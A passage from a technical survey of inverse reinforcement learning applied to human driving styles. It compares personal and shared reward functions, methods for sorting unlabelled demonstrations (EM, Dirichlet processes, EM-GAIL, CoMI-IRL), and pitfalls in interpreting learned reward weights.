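- Nasty: hit as many cars as possible.
- Right lane nice: stay in the right lane, but leave the road to avoid cars.
- Right lane nasty: drive off the road on the right, but come back to hit cars in the right lane.
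- Middle lane: stay in the middle and ignore all other cars.

For each style, Abbeel and Ng ran the algorithm for 30 rounds and picked one of the resulting policies by inspection. The table compares the demonstrated driving with the learned driving and gives some of the weights behind the learned policy.

| Style | Time in collision (driver / agent) | Time in right lane (driver / agent) | Collision weight | Middle-lane weight | Right-lane weight |
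|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0% / 0.01% | 60% / 60% | −0.077 | 0.008 | 0.032 |
| Nasty | 11.7% / 13.3% | 47% / 58% | 0.234 | 0.049 | 0.058 |
| Right lane nice | 0% / 0% | 71% / 74% | −0.106 | −0.039 | 0.093 |
| Right lane nasty | 6.0% / 5.7% | 29% / 27% | 0.108 | −0.067 | 0.059 |
| Middle lane | 6.0% / 5.4% | 0% / 0% | 0.009 | 0.813 | −0.510 |

The agents' driving closely matched the demonstrations. The largest gap Abbeel and Ng report is for the nasty style, where the driver spent 47% of the time in the middle lane and the agent spent 32%.

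The drivers in the last two styles were each in collision 6% of the time, but their weights differ. The collision weight is 0.108 for the driver who was looking for collisions and only 0.009 for the one who was ignoring other cars, whose middle-lane weight is 0.813. This difference would matter for predicting what the two drivers would do on an emptier road.

Abbeel and Ng say only that the weights generally make intuitive sense, but some of them don't. The middle-lane driver never entered the left or right lane and had no stated preference between them, yet the right lane has a weight of −0.51 and the left −0.28. The demonstrator, who had helped design the experiment, also exaggerated the styles, and ordinary drivers differ much less.

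Totals can also be close even when an agent has missed what defines a style. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports tests with simulated "lawful" and "outlaw" drivers. One version of the MMPBoost method produced a lawful agent that sometimes sped in the right lane and an outlaw agent that often sped near police cars. Both agents had missed the critical elements of the demonstrated behaviour, and this became clear only from watching them drive.

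### From acted styles to real drivers

In 2015, Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard applied the idea to real highway driving. Their method, like Opt-IRL in the roundabout comparison, considers only the single best trajectory under the current weights. *A Study on Learning and Simulating Personalized Car-Following Driving Style* (Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues, 2022) reports that the method produced distinct average accelerations and jerks for two users. This shows that it can distinguish between two drivers, but two are too few to show how reliably it does so.

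In *Driving with Style* (2019), Rosbach, James and colleagues at Volkswagen asked whether learned reward weights could replace weights tuned by an engineer. Their prototype car's planner generates about 4,000 short trajectories at a time and follows the one with the highest reward. The reward had 12 features, including the difference from a target speed, acceleration, jerk, and closeness to the lane centre and the kerb. The researchers recorded a human driving the car, with the detection of other road users switched off, and measured how much the planner's chosen trajectories differed from the human's in position and heading.

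Learning that started from random weights reduced this distance by 73% on a straight test road and 43% on a curvy one. Learning that started from the engineer's weights reduced it by 22% and 4%. Some of the 22% may come from specialising in one kind of road, because the engineer had produced one reward for driving in general, while the learning produced separate weights for straight and curvy roads. Rosbach and colleagues do not state how many people drove, and they did not compare individuals.

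### One reward for each of a hundred drivers

The most direct comparison of personal and common rewards comes from Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They used recordings of US Highway 101 from 7:50 to 8:05 one morning and picked 100 vehicles, half of which changed lanes. Their reward had eight features:

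- speed;
- forward acceleration, sideways acceleration and forward jerk;
- closeness in time to the car in front and to the car behind;
- collisions;
- how hard the driver's movements made other cars brake.

For each five-second clip, Huang and colleagues generated about 30 trajectories that the driver could have followed. Each combined a target speed within 5 m/s of the current speed with keeping the lane, moving left or moving right. They simulated how the surrounding cars would react to each trajectory, then fitted the weights by maximum entropy.

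The recovered weights made individual decisions easy to interpret. One driver's reward weighted speed above comfort and heavily penalized making others brake. It assigned a probability of nearly 75% to overtaking on the right, where nobody would have to slow down, and the driver did so. Another driver's reward weighted comfort most heavily, and it assigned a probability of 88% to staying in lane even though the left lane was faster.

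For the personal rewards, Huang and colleagues trained on 35 clips from each driver and tested on 15 others. For the common reward, they trained on 150 clips from 20 vehicles. The error is the distance between the car's actual position after five seconds and the nearest of the model's three most probable trajectories. The researchers first gave the model the recorded movements of the surrounding traffic, which would not be available in advance on a real road, and then replaced them with forecasts.

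| Model | Error with recorded traffic | Error with forecast traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Personal reward | 2.07 m | 2.32 m |
| Common reward | 2.68 m | 2.72 m |
| Hand-written rules for following and lane changes | 4.50 m | – |
| Constant velocity | 4.99 m | – |

The personal rewards reduced the error by 23% with recorded traffic and by 15% with forecasts. The personal rewards lost more accuracy when the forecasts came in, because they often put high weights on the gaps to other cars, and the forecasts got those gaps wrong. (The comparison with the last two rows is less fair. Those models made one prediction each, while the rewards had three attempts.)

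The true advantage of a personal reward is probably smaller than 23%. Each vehicle was in view for only 50 to 70 seconds, and fifty five-second clips add up to 250 seconds, so the clips must overlap. If they were evenly spaced, they would start about a second apart, and each would share about four seconds with the next. Huang and colleagues chose the test clips at random, so nearly every test clip would have overlapped with a clip in the same driver's training set. The personal reward had therefore been trained on most of the traffic situation on which it was tested.

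There is also no way to separate a driver's usual style from the circumstances of the trip. A person who was late for work that morning would get the reward function of a hurried driver. To show that the weights describe the person's usual driving, one would have to test them on the same person's driving on another day.

### Following the car ahead

Car-following studies often have repeated recordings of the same driver. Sheng and colleagues used data from cars driven around Ann Arbor, Michigan, with no prescribed routes or times. They kept drivers with more than ten recorded events, each lasting at least 30 seconds behind the same car, and fitted a separate reward to each of 42 drivers. They divided speed and distance to the car ahead into five ranges each, and made each of the 25 combinations a feature. One driver's highest weight was for driving at 28 to 33 m/s with a gap of 24 to 48 metres.

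Sheng and colleagues then sorted the 42 rewards into four groups to help new drivers with too few recordings for a reward of their own. A program finds the group whose speeds and distances are most similar to the new driver's and assigns that group's average reward. They tested this on seven further drivers, counting a group as right if it was the closest to a reward fitted to the driver's remaining events. With fewer than six events per driver, the program picked the right group less than 60% of the time. With six, eight or nine events, it was right for six of the seven drivers (85.7%; 95% confidence interval 42% to almost 100%). The test measures whether two procedures agree, not whether either describes the driver correctly. The study does not compare personal rewards with a common one.

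A personal model seems to have plenty to capture in car-following. *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models* (2026) splits the variation that a model leaves unexplained into stable differences between drivers (75.3%) and differences in how one driver responds to the same situation (24.7%). Even a perfect description of a driver's average behaviour would miss the second part, which limits what personal weights could achieve in such data.

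### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies differ on how much is gained by treating drivers individually, partly because drivers had more freedom in some than in others. Morales and Ferreri (2026), in *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers*, found that a common reward transferred well to new people. Ten pairs of people drove small one-person vehicles side by side along office corridors while talking. The researchers fitted a common reward ten times, each time leaving out one pair and testing the reward on that pair. The average log-probability of the left-out pair's choices was −3.360, compared with −3.346 for a reward fitted to all the pairs, −3.786 for a reward with equal weights, and −4.774 for random choice. Including a pair's own data so made its choices only about 1.4% more probable. But Morales and Ferreri didn't fit a separate reward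 to any pair, and everyone had the same instructions, narrow corridors and low speed limit, which left little room for personal style.

In *Driving Like Yourself*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) had fifty people repeatedly drive the same four one-kilometre routes in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. They measured style by comparing the distributions of ten driving indicators on a scale where 1 means identical. Repeated drives by the same person scored 0.941 and drives by different people scored 0.681, so individual styles were consistent and distinct.

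Copying those styles was much harder. A neural driving system without personal tuning scored 0.665 for similarity to the drivers. Dong and colleagues then trained a second network to recognise style and used it to tune the system to each person, which raised the average to 0.680. That closes only about 5% of the gap to 0.941 and leaves the system about as similar to its driver as another driver would be. Still, 50 participants preferred the tuned version 76% of the time on one route and 72% on another. Systems tuned to groups of aggressive, normal or conservative drivers scored only 0.61 to 0.62, lower than both the individually tuned and untuned systems.

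In a separate comparison of five ways to teach the system a style, inverse reinforcement learning scored lowest at 0.659, compared with 0.681 for behaviour cloning and 0.706 for the researchers' own method. Although this was one implementation in one driving system, recovering a reward is not necessarily the best way to imitate someone, even if it is the best way to describe what they want.

Much current work on driving styles no longer tries to infer weights from demonstrations. *Learning Personalized Driving Styles via Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) collects a dataset for each style and rewards a planner for staying close to the recorded trajectories. *Drive My Way* (2026) sets the weights on safety, efficiency and comfort from a spoken-style instruction and the traffic situation, and experts check the result. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026)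 learns weights for labelled styles, but from comparisons between trajectories. Its method gave an aggressive style an overtaking weight of 2.7 and a collision weight near zero, and a timid style an overtaking weight of zero and a collision penalty of 2.4. A standard cross-entropy loss found the same pattern, but with an overtaking weight of 1.4 for the aggressive style and a collision penalty of 0.8 for the timid one. Both sets of weights fit the labels "aggressive" and "timid", so a label alone does not determine how strong the preference is.

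### What a weight says about a person

Rescaling the features can reverse the order of a driver's weights even though the driver has not changed. On the ten-stretch road, the slow driver's weights are 0.52 for time and 0.48 for risk. Huang and colleagues, like Wu and colleagues, divide each feature by its largest value, which here means dividing time by 2 and risk by 3. In these units, the same driver's weights, rescaled to add up to 1, are 0.42 for time and 0.58 for risk. β has to rise to keep the choices equally predictable.

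| Driver | Weight on time, original units | Weight on time, features divided by their maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Slow | 0.52 | 0.42 |

The fast driver has the higher weight on time in both columns. Comparing two drivers on one feature is therefore safer than ranking a single driver's features, which Huang and colleagues do when they mark each driver's three most important ones. The comparison still requires the same features and scaling for both drivers. A single very risky manoeuvre raises a dataset's maximum for risk, which raises the weight on risk for every driver in that dataset.

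The overall size of the weights also complicates matters. Many maximum-entropy fits leave out β and do not require the weights to add up to 1. Morales and Ferreri note that a driver whose choices are more predictable then gets larger weights on everything. Only the ratios between the weights describe the driver's preferences.

The inferred weights also absorb the effects of features missing from the model. Suppose the slow lane is full of lorries. A driver with w = 0.67 would be indifferent between the lanes on time and risk alone, but dislikes following lorries, which lowers the reward of the slow lane by 0.44 on each stretch. This driver goes fast nine times in ten, like the fast driver, so a model that includes only time and risk returns w = 0.81. The model would then mispredict the driver's choices on a road without lorries.

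A weight near zero can mean that a driver doesn't care about a feature, or that the recordings don't show whether they do. If every available trajectory has the same amount of a feature, the maximum-entropy gradient for its weight is always zero. Huang and colleagues, like Morales and Ferreri, also apply a small penalty to large weights to prevent overfitting, and without a gradient from the data, this penalty pulls the weight to zero. Morales and Ferreri faced a version of this problem because their drivers were almost always at cruising speed, and a fit without slow moments would not have penalized standing still. They therefore took a quarter of their samples from moments below 0.6 m/s.

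Limits on behaviour can look like preferences too. The vehicles in that experiment had a speed governor set at 1.24 m/s, and many of the recorded speeds are close to that limit. A driver who wanted to go at 2 m/s therefore looks the same as one content with 1.24 m/s. Traffic can have the same effect. One of Sheng and colleagues' four groups seems to prefer low speeds and short gaps, but they point out that people usually drive this way in heavy traffic. Those drivers may simply have travelled at busier times. Huang and colleagues fixed the collision weight at −10 for everyone because this made the predictions more accurate, so that weight doesn't show how careful any particular driver is.

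Differences between drivers show more clearly in some situations than in others. *NOVA* (2026), which fits car-following equations instead of rewards, measures a driver's aggressiveness by how much their acceleration varies. Aggressiveness had the strongest effect on driving in the transition between congestion and free-flowing traffic, so an aggressive driver recorded only at a steady speed could look average.

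The weights that matter most for safety may be the hardest to recover, because drivers rarely get into dangerous situations. In *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections*, Khakpour, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a model with ten parameters to each of 819 vehicles at four intersections in Washington, D.C. The model reproduced the recorded trajectories with an average error of one metre. But the researchers could not determine two of the parameters from the recordings, the weights on steering effort and on avoiding predicted conflicts with crossing traffic. When they simulated conflicts tighter than any in the data, 43% ended in a collision. The collisions stopped only after they set both weights based on safety and comfort targets and strengthened a separate penalty for contact.

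## How can fast and slow drivers be separated when the data are not labelled?

Traffic recordings often don't include drivers' names, and even a name may not be enough. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a driver who heads safely to the shop one day and rushes to a meeting the next. The task is then to find which of several reward functions, or intentions, produced each trip. This is circular because the recordings include neither the groups of trips needed to fit each function's weights nor the weights needed to sort the trips into groups.

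### Sorting and fitting in turn

Expectation-maximisation (EM), a general statistical method for data with missing labels, gets around this by starting from a guess. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues applied it to reward functions. Suppose there are K groups, and group j has reward weights w_j and accounts for a share ρ_j of all trips. The procedure has four steps:

1. Guess the weights and share of each group.
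2. For each trip i, compute the probability that it belongs to each group j: z_ij = ρ_j·P(trip i | w_j) / Σ ρ_k·P(trip i | w_k), where the sum runs over all the groups k.
3. Set each share ρ_j to the average of z_ij over the trips. Refit w_j to all the trips by maximum likelihood, with trip i counting z_ij times.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

P(trip i | w_j) is the product of the noisy-choice probabilities of all the actions in the trip. Step 3 is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning for one demonstrator, except that some trips count for more than others. Each round raises the probability of the whole record or leaves it unchanged, but the procedure can settle on a solution that is not the best.

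Three unlabelled drivers on the ten-stretch road go fast on nine, five and one of the stretches, respectively. With β still at 5, the initial guess is that there are two equally common groups, with w = 0.75 and w = 0.60. Under this guess, a driver in the faster group goes fast on a given stretch with probability 0.78, and a driver in the slower group with probability 0.27. Each fast choice is therefore 2.9 times as likely to come from the faster group, and each slow choice is 3.3 times as likely to come from the slower group.

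For the driver with nine fast choices, multiplying these ratios gives odds of about 4,300 to 1, or a probability of 0.9998, that the driver belongs to the faster group. The probability is 0.35 for the driver with five fast choices and 0.00007 for the driver with one.

In step 3, the faster group counts the first driver almost fully and the middle driver about one-third. That makes 13.5 choices, of which 10.7 are fast, and the formula for w gives 0.758. The slower group gets 0.596. The next rounds go as follows:

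| Round | Probability that the middle driver is in the faster group | New w, faster group | New w, slower group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.758 | 0.596 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.767 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.781 | 0.605 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.798 | 0.608 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.807 | 0.610 |
| Final | 0.01 | 0.811 | 0.610 |

Without the middle driver, a single round would have given weights of 0.81 and 0.52, the same as when the drivers' names are known. With the middle driver, the slower group ends up at 0.61, which describes someone who goes fast on three stretches in ten, unlike either of the group's two members. Sorting still pools different drivers, but only within a group.

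The starting guesses also determined whether EM grouped the middle driver with the fast one or the slow one. When EM starts from 0.73 and 0.58, which mirror the first guesses around the tie at 2/3, it groups the middle driver with the fast one and returns weights of 0.72 and 0.52. This solution fits the record exactly as well as the first. A common precaution is to run EM from several starting points and keep the most probable result, but here the two solutions would be equally probable.

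EM also requires the choices to be grouped by trip. If every trip were only one stretch long, a record of ten fast and ten slow choices would fit one driver who chose fast or slow with equal probability just as well as an even mixture of the fast driver and the slow one. Longer trips can distinguish these explanations by showing that the same person made nine fast choices out of ten, which a driver choosing with equal probability would rarely do.

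### Seven algorithms and four driving styles

Before testing EM, Babeş-Vroman and colleagues compared seven algorithms on demonstrations with a single intention. Five were mentioned earlier: maximum likelihood over actions, maximum entropy, projection, policy matching and MWAL. The other two, LPAL and LPIRL, use linear programming. LPAL returns only a policy, while LPIRL, which Babeş-Vroman and colleagues derived from it, also returns reward weights.

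The test used a 16-by-16 grid divided into 16 regions that differed in reward. Each move had a 30% chance of being replaced by a random one, and trips were cut off after 60 steps. With 30 or more trips, the maximum-likelihood agent earned the most reward. LPAL and LPIRL also did well, but maximum entropy did worse, which Babeş-Vroman and colleagues attributed to the short trips. Algorithms that gave the recorded trips a higher probability generally earned more reward.

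The first test of EM used a 5-by-5 grid with puddles between the start and the goal. One demonstrator always went around the puddles, and the other ignored them. The data were 12 unlabelled trips, five from the first demonstrator and seven from the second. EM sorted the clear cases correctly and assigned the ambiguous ones partly to each group. For example, it gave one trip by the demonstrator who ignored puddles a 0.3 probability of coming from the other.

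Some ambiguity is unavoidable, because someone who ignores puddles can still miss them by chance. Maximum likelihood tends to produce a reward that explains such luck as a preference. In another example on the same kind of grid, Babeş-Vroman and colleagues fitted a reward to a single trip that reached the goal without touching a puddle. The fitted reward was lower for puddles than for dry ground, although the demonstrator could have taken one of many equally short routes by chance.

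The third test used a highway simulator like Abbeel and Ng's. One person acted out four styles:

| Style | Other cars | Leaving the road |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Avoids them | Avoids it |
| Student | Avoids them | Doesn't mind |
| Demolition | Hits every one | Avoids it |
| Nasty | Hits every one | Doesn't mind |

The features were speed, the number of collisions and the number of times off the road. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues ran EM for ten rounds with six groups. They then gave the program a new trip in the Student style and measured its agent's reward by the Student's standards.

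To decide how the agent should drive, the program computes the probability that the new trip belongs to each group, averages the groups' rewards using these probabilities, and plans for the average. Suppose two equally common groups on the ten-stretch road have weights of 0.81 and 0.52, and a new driver goes fast on the first stretch. The driver then belongs to the faster group with probability 0.9, so the averaged weight is 0.78 and the agent goes fast. Because a policy's value is a weighted sum, planning for the averaged reward gives the highest expected reward if the groups' rewards are correct. One weakness is that a group with more predictable choices gets larger weights and more influence on the average, because Babeş-Vroman and colleagues used the same β for every group and left the overall size of the weights free.

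They tried all seven algorithms inside EM, and the two that maximise likelihood, maximum likelihood over actions and maximum entropy, did best. Maximum entropy did better than it had on the grid, though the trips here were also longer. They also compared EM with two simpler approaches, one that learned only from the new trip and one that treated all the recordings, old and new, as one driver's. EM made much better use of the data than either.

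Pooling is especially harmful here because some styles hit every car and others avoid them. It would produce an intermediate collision weight, which is no use to an agent that should drive like the Student. However, the styles were extreme, one person acted out all of them, and only the Student was used as a test. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues also report only the reward earned on the highway, not whether the six groups matched the four styles.

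### Ten drivers in simulated traffic

Likmeta, Metelli and colleagues (2021), in *Dealing with multiple experts and non-stationarity in inverse reinforcement learning*, applied EM to ten different people. Each of them drove 50 trips of 40 seconds on a simulated three-lane highway, about five and a half hours in total. They decided only when to change lanes, while an automatic controller managed the speed and kept a safe distance. The reward had three features, all of them penalties:

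- free right: the driver could move to the right but hasn't;
- lane change: a fixed penalty for each change;
- distance in front: a penalty that grows as the car ahead gets closer.

The third feature also captures a wish to go fast, because the controller speeds up whenever the road ahead is clear.

Likmeta and colleagues knew who had driven each trip. Their program therefore sorted ten drivers with 50 trips each, which is much easier than sorting 500 separate trips. In step 3 of EM, it used Σ-GIRL, the method that looks for weights under which small changes in driving bring no gain. With four groups, it found these weights:

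| Group | Drivers | Free right | Lane change | Distance in front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice, Eve, Grace | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| 2 | Bob, Carol, Chuck, Dan, Erin | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.91 |
| 3 | Craig | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | Judy | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.00 |

Drivers in group 1 kept to the right and overtook slow vehicles. Drivers in group 2 rarely used the right lane and focused on keeping their speed up. Craig moved right at the first opportunity, while Judy rarely changed lanes and took longer to decide.

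The drivers in groups 1 and 2 may still have avoided needless lane changes, even though their weights on lane changes are zero. Likmeta and colleagues explain that a needless change reduces speed and leaves a free lane on the right, so the other two penalties already discourage it.

Likmeta and colleagues also grouped the drivers by feature expectations alone, using k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. This put Bob and Dan with Alice, Eve and Grace, put Craig with Judy, and left Chuck alone. Likmeta and colleagues prefer the groups based on rewards, because Chuck had unusual feature expectations but the same aims as the other fast drivers. This is hard to check because nobody knows the drivers' true reward weights. Grouping Craig with Judy is also reasonable, for instance, since neither ever changed lanes to the left.

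Imitation gave some support for grouping drivers by reward. A program trained to copy one driver often predicted others in the same group poorly, which suggests that people with similar aims can drive quite differently. It could also mean that the drivers' aims are less similar than the grouping implies.

Likmeta and colleagues also compared how much reward drivers earned under each group's weights. Members earned more than non-members in all four groups, but this is weak evidence, because EM fits the weights and the group memberships to each other. They then trained an agent on each group's reward. In groups 1, 3 and 4, the agent earned more than the human drivers did. In group 2, which contains half the drivers, the training failed and the agent did worst of all, so we can learn little from the test about that group's weights.

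Σ-GIRL may also have distorted the weights, because the drivers here chose between three separate manoeuvres. As on the ten-stretch road, the weights it estimates can make drivers who occasionally choose badly appear indifferent.

### How many groups?

EM needs the number of groups in advance. Choosing the number that best fits the data doesn't work, because an extra group can always improve the fit. When Likmeta and colleagues allowed more than four groups, the additional groups had weights close to those of existing ones, so they judged four to be enough. Extra groups were also redundant in the puddle test, where Babeş-Vroman and colleagues asked for five groups with only two demonstrators, and EM returned two distinct policies and three copies.

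A Dirichlet process lets the data influence the number of groups. Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use one that goes through the trips one at a time and reassigns each of them. If there are M trips in total and M_k of the other trips are in group k, the probabilities before looking at the driving are

P(join group k) = M_k / (M − 1 + α)

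P(start a new group) = α / (M − 1 + α)

The Chinese restaurant process assigns trips to groups in the way diners might choose tables, usually joining busy ones but occasionally taking an empty one. A higher concentration parameter α makes new groups more likely. The program then multiplies the probability of joining each group by the trip's probability under that group's reward, using a freshly initialised reward for a new group.

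This method can put the middle driver on the ten-stretch road in a separate group. Suppose there are 20 trips, with 12 already in a group with w = 0.81 and seven in a group with w = 0.52. The remaining trip has five fast choices. With α = 1, its starting probabilities are 0.60 for joining the first group, 0.35 for joining the second and 0.05 for starting a new one. The trip has a probability of about 6 in a million under either existing group, but about 1 in 1,000 under a new group that starts with w = 0.67. It therefore starts a new group with probability 0.90. If the new group started with w = 0.9 instead, the trip would almost certainly join an old group, so the program has to go through the trips repeatedly.

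Bighashdel and colleagues tested the method on grid worlds with one to six true reward functions and 16 trips for each function. They compared it with versions fixed at two and at five groups. The fixed versions imitated the demonstrators worse when they had too few or too many groups, while the adaptive method's performance depended less on the true number of reward functions. The extra copies in the puddle test did no harm, but extra groups may have done harm here because they left fewer trips for fitting each reward.

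The researcher still has to choose α. With 20 trips, α = 1 implies about 3.6 groups on average before anyone looks at the driving, and α = 5 implies about 8.5. In the tests, values between 0.5 and 1 worked best. Lower values produced fewer groups, higher values produced more, and both made the imitation worse. The tests also used small worlds in which the program could solve the planning problem repeatedly, which is much harder in continuous traffic.

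### Trips that partly coincide

Drivers with different intentions often do the same thing for part of a trip. Three drivers heading for different motorway exits, for example, follow the same road until the first exit. In *Model-free inverse reinforcement learning with multi-intention, unlabeled, and overlapping demonstrations*, Bighashdel, Jancura and Dubbelman (2022) call a state and an action a shared pair if they occur together under more than one intention.

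When EM sorts whole trips, a choice that fast and slow drivers are equally likely to make gives it no information about which group the driver belongs to. The choice multiplies both groups' probabilities by the same factor, which cancels out. A trip made up almost entirely of such choices therefore remains ambiguous.

Some neural-network methods handle shared pairs less well. They build on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains two networks against each other. One network drives, and the other, the discriminator, learns to tell this driving from the demonstrations. The driving network gets a higher reward the more its actions look like demonstrations to the discriminator. InfoGAIL and IntentionGAIL, two equivalent methods from 2017, extend GAIL to several intentions. They give the driving network an intention to follow and add a bonus that is larger the more clearly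 its actions reveal that intention:

reward = −log(1 − D(s,a)) + λ·log P(intention | s,a)

D is the discriminator's estimate that the action came from a demonstration, and λ sets the size of the bonus. Before the first exit, even perfect imitation doesn't show which of the three exits the driver will take, so the best estimate of P is 1/3 and the agent loses λ·log 3 of reward despite driving correctly. The loss grows with the number of intentions that share the action. This gives the agent an incentive to drive distinctively where the real drivers all behaved alike.

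Bighashdel and colleagues removed this bonus in their own method, EM-GAIL. It has a discriminator for each intention, so the agent only has to match the demonstrations that belong to its intention. Another network estimates which intention each demonstrated action belongs to. The program trains this network on the agent's own driving, which is labelled because the program chose the agent's intention. They prove that, once training has reached its optimum, an action's reward is no longer lower when intentions share that action, but the proof does not guarantee that training reaches the optimum.

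In a simple driving simulation, an agent steered at constant speed along one of two curved paths. Bighashdel and colleagues moved the second destination closer to the first to increase the overlap. They scored separability from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect) by how well a standard clustering method could sort the demonstrations. InfoGAIL did well until separability fell below about 0.2, then got worse. EM-GAIL performed about equally well throughout. Ordinary GAIL, which assumes a single intention, failed at every level.

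They also tested the methods on simulated robots. The table gives the share of demonstrated actions that each method assigned to the right intention.

| Task | Intentions | Gaussian mixture | InfoGAIL | EM-GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot | 2 | 97.8% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Running robot | 3 | 68.3% | 79.5% | 96.5% |
| Robot arm | 2 | 88.9% | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Robot arm | 3 | 62.8% | 72.0% | 97.1% |
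| Robot arm | 4 | 52.6% | 52.4% | 96.8% |

The choice of method hardly mattered on these two robots when there were two intentions, but with four intentions InfoGAIL did no better than a Gaussian mixture, which only looks for clusters in the states and actions. EM-GAIL requires the number of intentions as an input, a limitation that Bighashdel and colleagues leave to future work.

### Sorting the behaviour first

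All these methods sort demonstrations and fit rewards at the same time. In *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026) argue for sorting the trips by behaviour first and fitting the rewards afterwards, because methods that do both at once usually need to be given the number of groups and make mistakes that are hard to trace. If an agent drives badly, the program may have sorted the trips wrongly or failed to learn a reward, and each error can cause the other. Sorting first also lets a researcher inspect the groups before fitting any rewards, and add a new kind of behaviour without starting again.

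Their method, CoMI-IRL, works in three stages:

1. A neural network turns each trip into a short list of numbers. The program runs every trip through the network twice, with different parts of the network randomly switched off, and trains it to give similar numbers both times and different numbers for different trips. It also trains the network to give similar numbers for segments of the same trip.
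2. The program links each trip to those with the most similar numbers. If the trips fall into separate clusters, these become the groups. Otherwise, the program looks for densely linked communities, tries many settings, and keeps the grouping that changes least when the settings change slightly.
3. It fits a reward to each group separately, using GAIL or a related method called AIRL.

Mone and colleagues compared CoMI-IRL with Ess-InfoGAIL, a 2023 method based on InfoGAIL that needs the number of groups, K, and a small set of labelled trips. The demonstrations came from simulated robots they had trained to pursue three or six different aims, with 100 trips for each. The table gives normalised mutual information, which is 1 if the groups match the true aims and 0 if they are unrelated. K-means grouped the original trips, without the neural network.

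| Robot (number of aims) | CoMI-IRL | Ess-InfoGAIL, correct K | Ess-InfoGAIL, wrong K | K-means, correct K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (6) | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.53–0.54 | 0.43 |
| Pusher (6) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.62–0.74 | 1.00 |
| Walker (3) | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.34–0.36 | 0.53 |
| Hopper (3) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.42–0.58 | 1.00 |
| HalfCheetah (3) | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.35–0.62 | 0.71 |

CoMI-IRL matched or beat Ess-InfoGAIL on all five robots without needing K, the number of clusters, in advance, and its agents performed significantly better on every robot. On Pusher and Hopper, however, k-means clustered the data perfectly when given the correct K, so those two tasks show little benefit from the neural network.

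The network helps even less with the recovered rewards. Mone and colleagues measured each reward's distance from the true one, where 0 is a perfect match. The table compares the better of CoMI-IRL's two versions with Ess-InfoGAIL and a simpler method that sorts the original trips by their links and then fits rewards in the same way.

| Robot | CoMI-IRL | Sorting without the neural network | Ess-InfoGAIL, correct K |
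|---|---|---|---|
| Pusher | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Hopper | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| Walker | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.68 |

CoMI-IRL's rewards were significantly closer to the true reward than Ess-InfoGAIL's on all four robots, but not significantly closer than the simpler method's. On Walker, the simpler method's rewards were about as good as CoMI-IRL's, even though it scored only 0.50 for mutual information, compared with 0.78 for CoMI-IRL. The advantage over Ess-InfoGAIL therefore seems to come mainly from sorting the demonstrations first and from how the rewards are fitted, rather than from the neural network.

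Mone and colleagues also tried a Bayesian method that infers the number of groups. One iteration with full planning would have taken about 50 hours, while all of CoMI-IRL took about two hours. They therefore ran a version without planning, which failed to separate the aims on any of the five robots. This shows how hard such methods are to use on continuous tasks, but not how well the full version would work.

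On Reacher, a two-jointed arm that moves its tip to one of six targets, CoMI-IRL found 12 groups instead of six because it split the trips to each target by which way the elbow bent. Mone and colleagues count this as a discovery, because a user can choose how the arm should reach. But the true reward depended only on the distance to the target, so each pair of groups had the same aim. The separate rewards were further from the true one (0.71) than those of Ess-InfoGAIL with the correct K (0.62). They were closer (0.54) only after the researchers combined them by taking the highest reward in each situation.

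The same thing could happen with drivers. On the ten-stretch road, the driver with w = 0.81 goes fast on nine stretches in ten. If going fast added four units of risk instead of two, that driver, with the same weights and β, would go fast on only about six. A program that sorts by behaviour could put the two trips in different groups, while EM with the correct features would infer the same weights from both. Mone and colleagues have not yet tested CoMI-IRL on real-world data, where they expect the differences between groups to be subtler.

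## What do drivers share, and do their preferences stay fixed?

Sorting drivers into groups treats the members of a group as identical and the groups as unrelated. On the ten-stretch road, the slower group's weight of 0.61 suited neither of its members, and the fast driver's record did nothing to improve it. Yet drivers may have a lot in common. Morales and Ferreri tested a common reward on left-out pairs, and it ranked the drivers' actual choices among the alternatives at 0.898 on average, where 1 is the best and 0.5 is chance. The worst-predicted pair still scored 0.848. Richer models let drivers share part of their reward and differ in the rest, and some also let one driver's reward change during a trip.

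### A population of rewards

A hierarchical Bayesian model treats each driver's reward function as a draw from a shared population distribution, and it learns both from the recordings. Through that distribution, each driver's recordings inform the estimates for all the others.

Suppose the weights on time in a population follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.15. A new driver has been recorded on only three stretches and made the fast choice on each. Based on these choices alone, the estimate of w would be 1, the highest value allowed, but combining them with the population distribution gives a most plausible value of 0.80. For the fast driver, who made nine fast choices in ten, including the population distribution only lowers the estimate from 0.81 to 0.79. With 90 fast choices in 100, the estimate would stay at 0.81.

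Using population data to estimate a driver's weight makes the estimate worse when the driver is unlike the population. If nearly everyone in the data was in a hurry, the model might learn a mean of 0.81 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The slow driver would then get a weight of 0.67 instead of 0.52, and the model would predict fast choices half the time. Even after 100 stretches with only ten fast choices, the estimate would still be 0.56.

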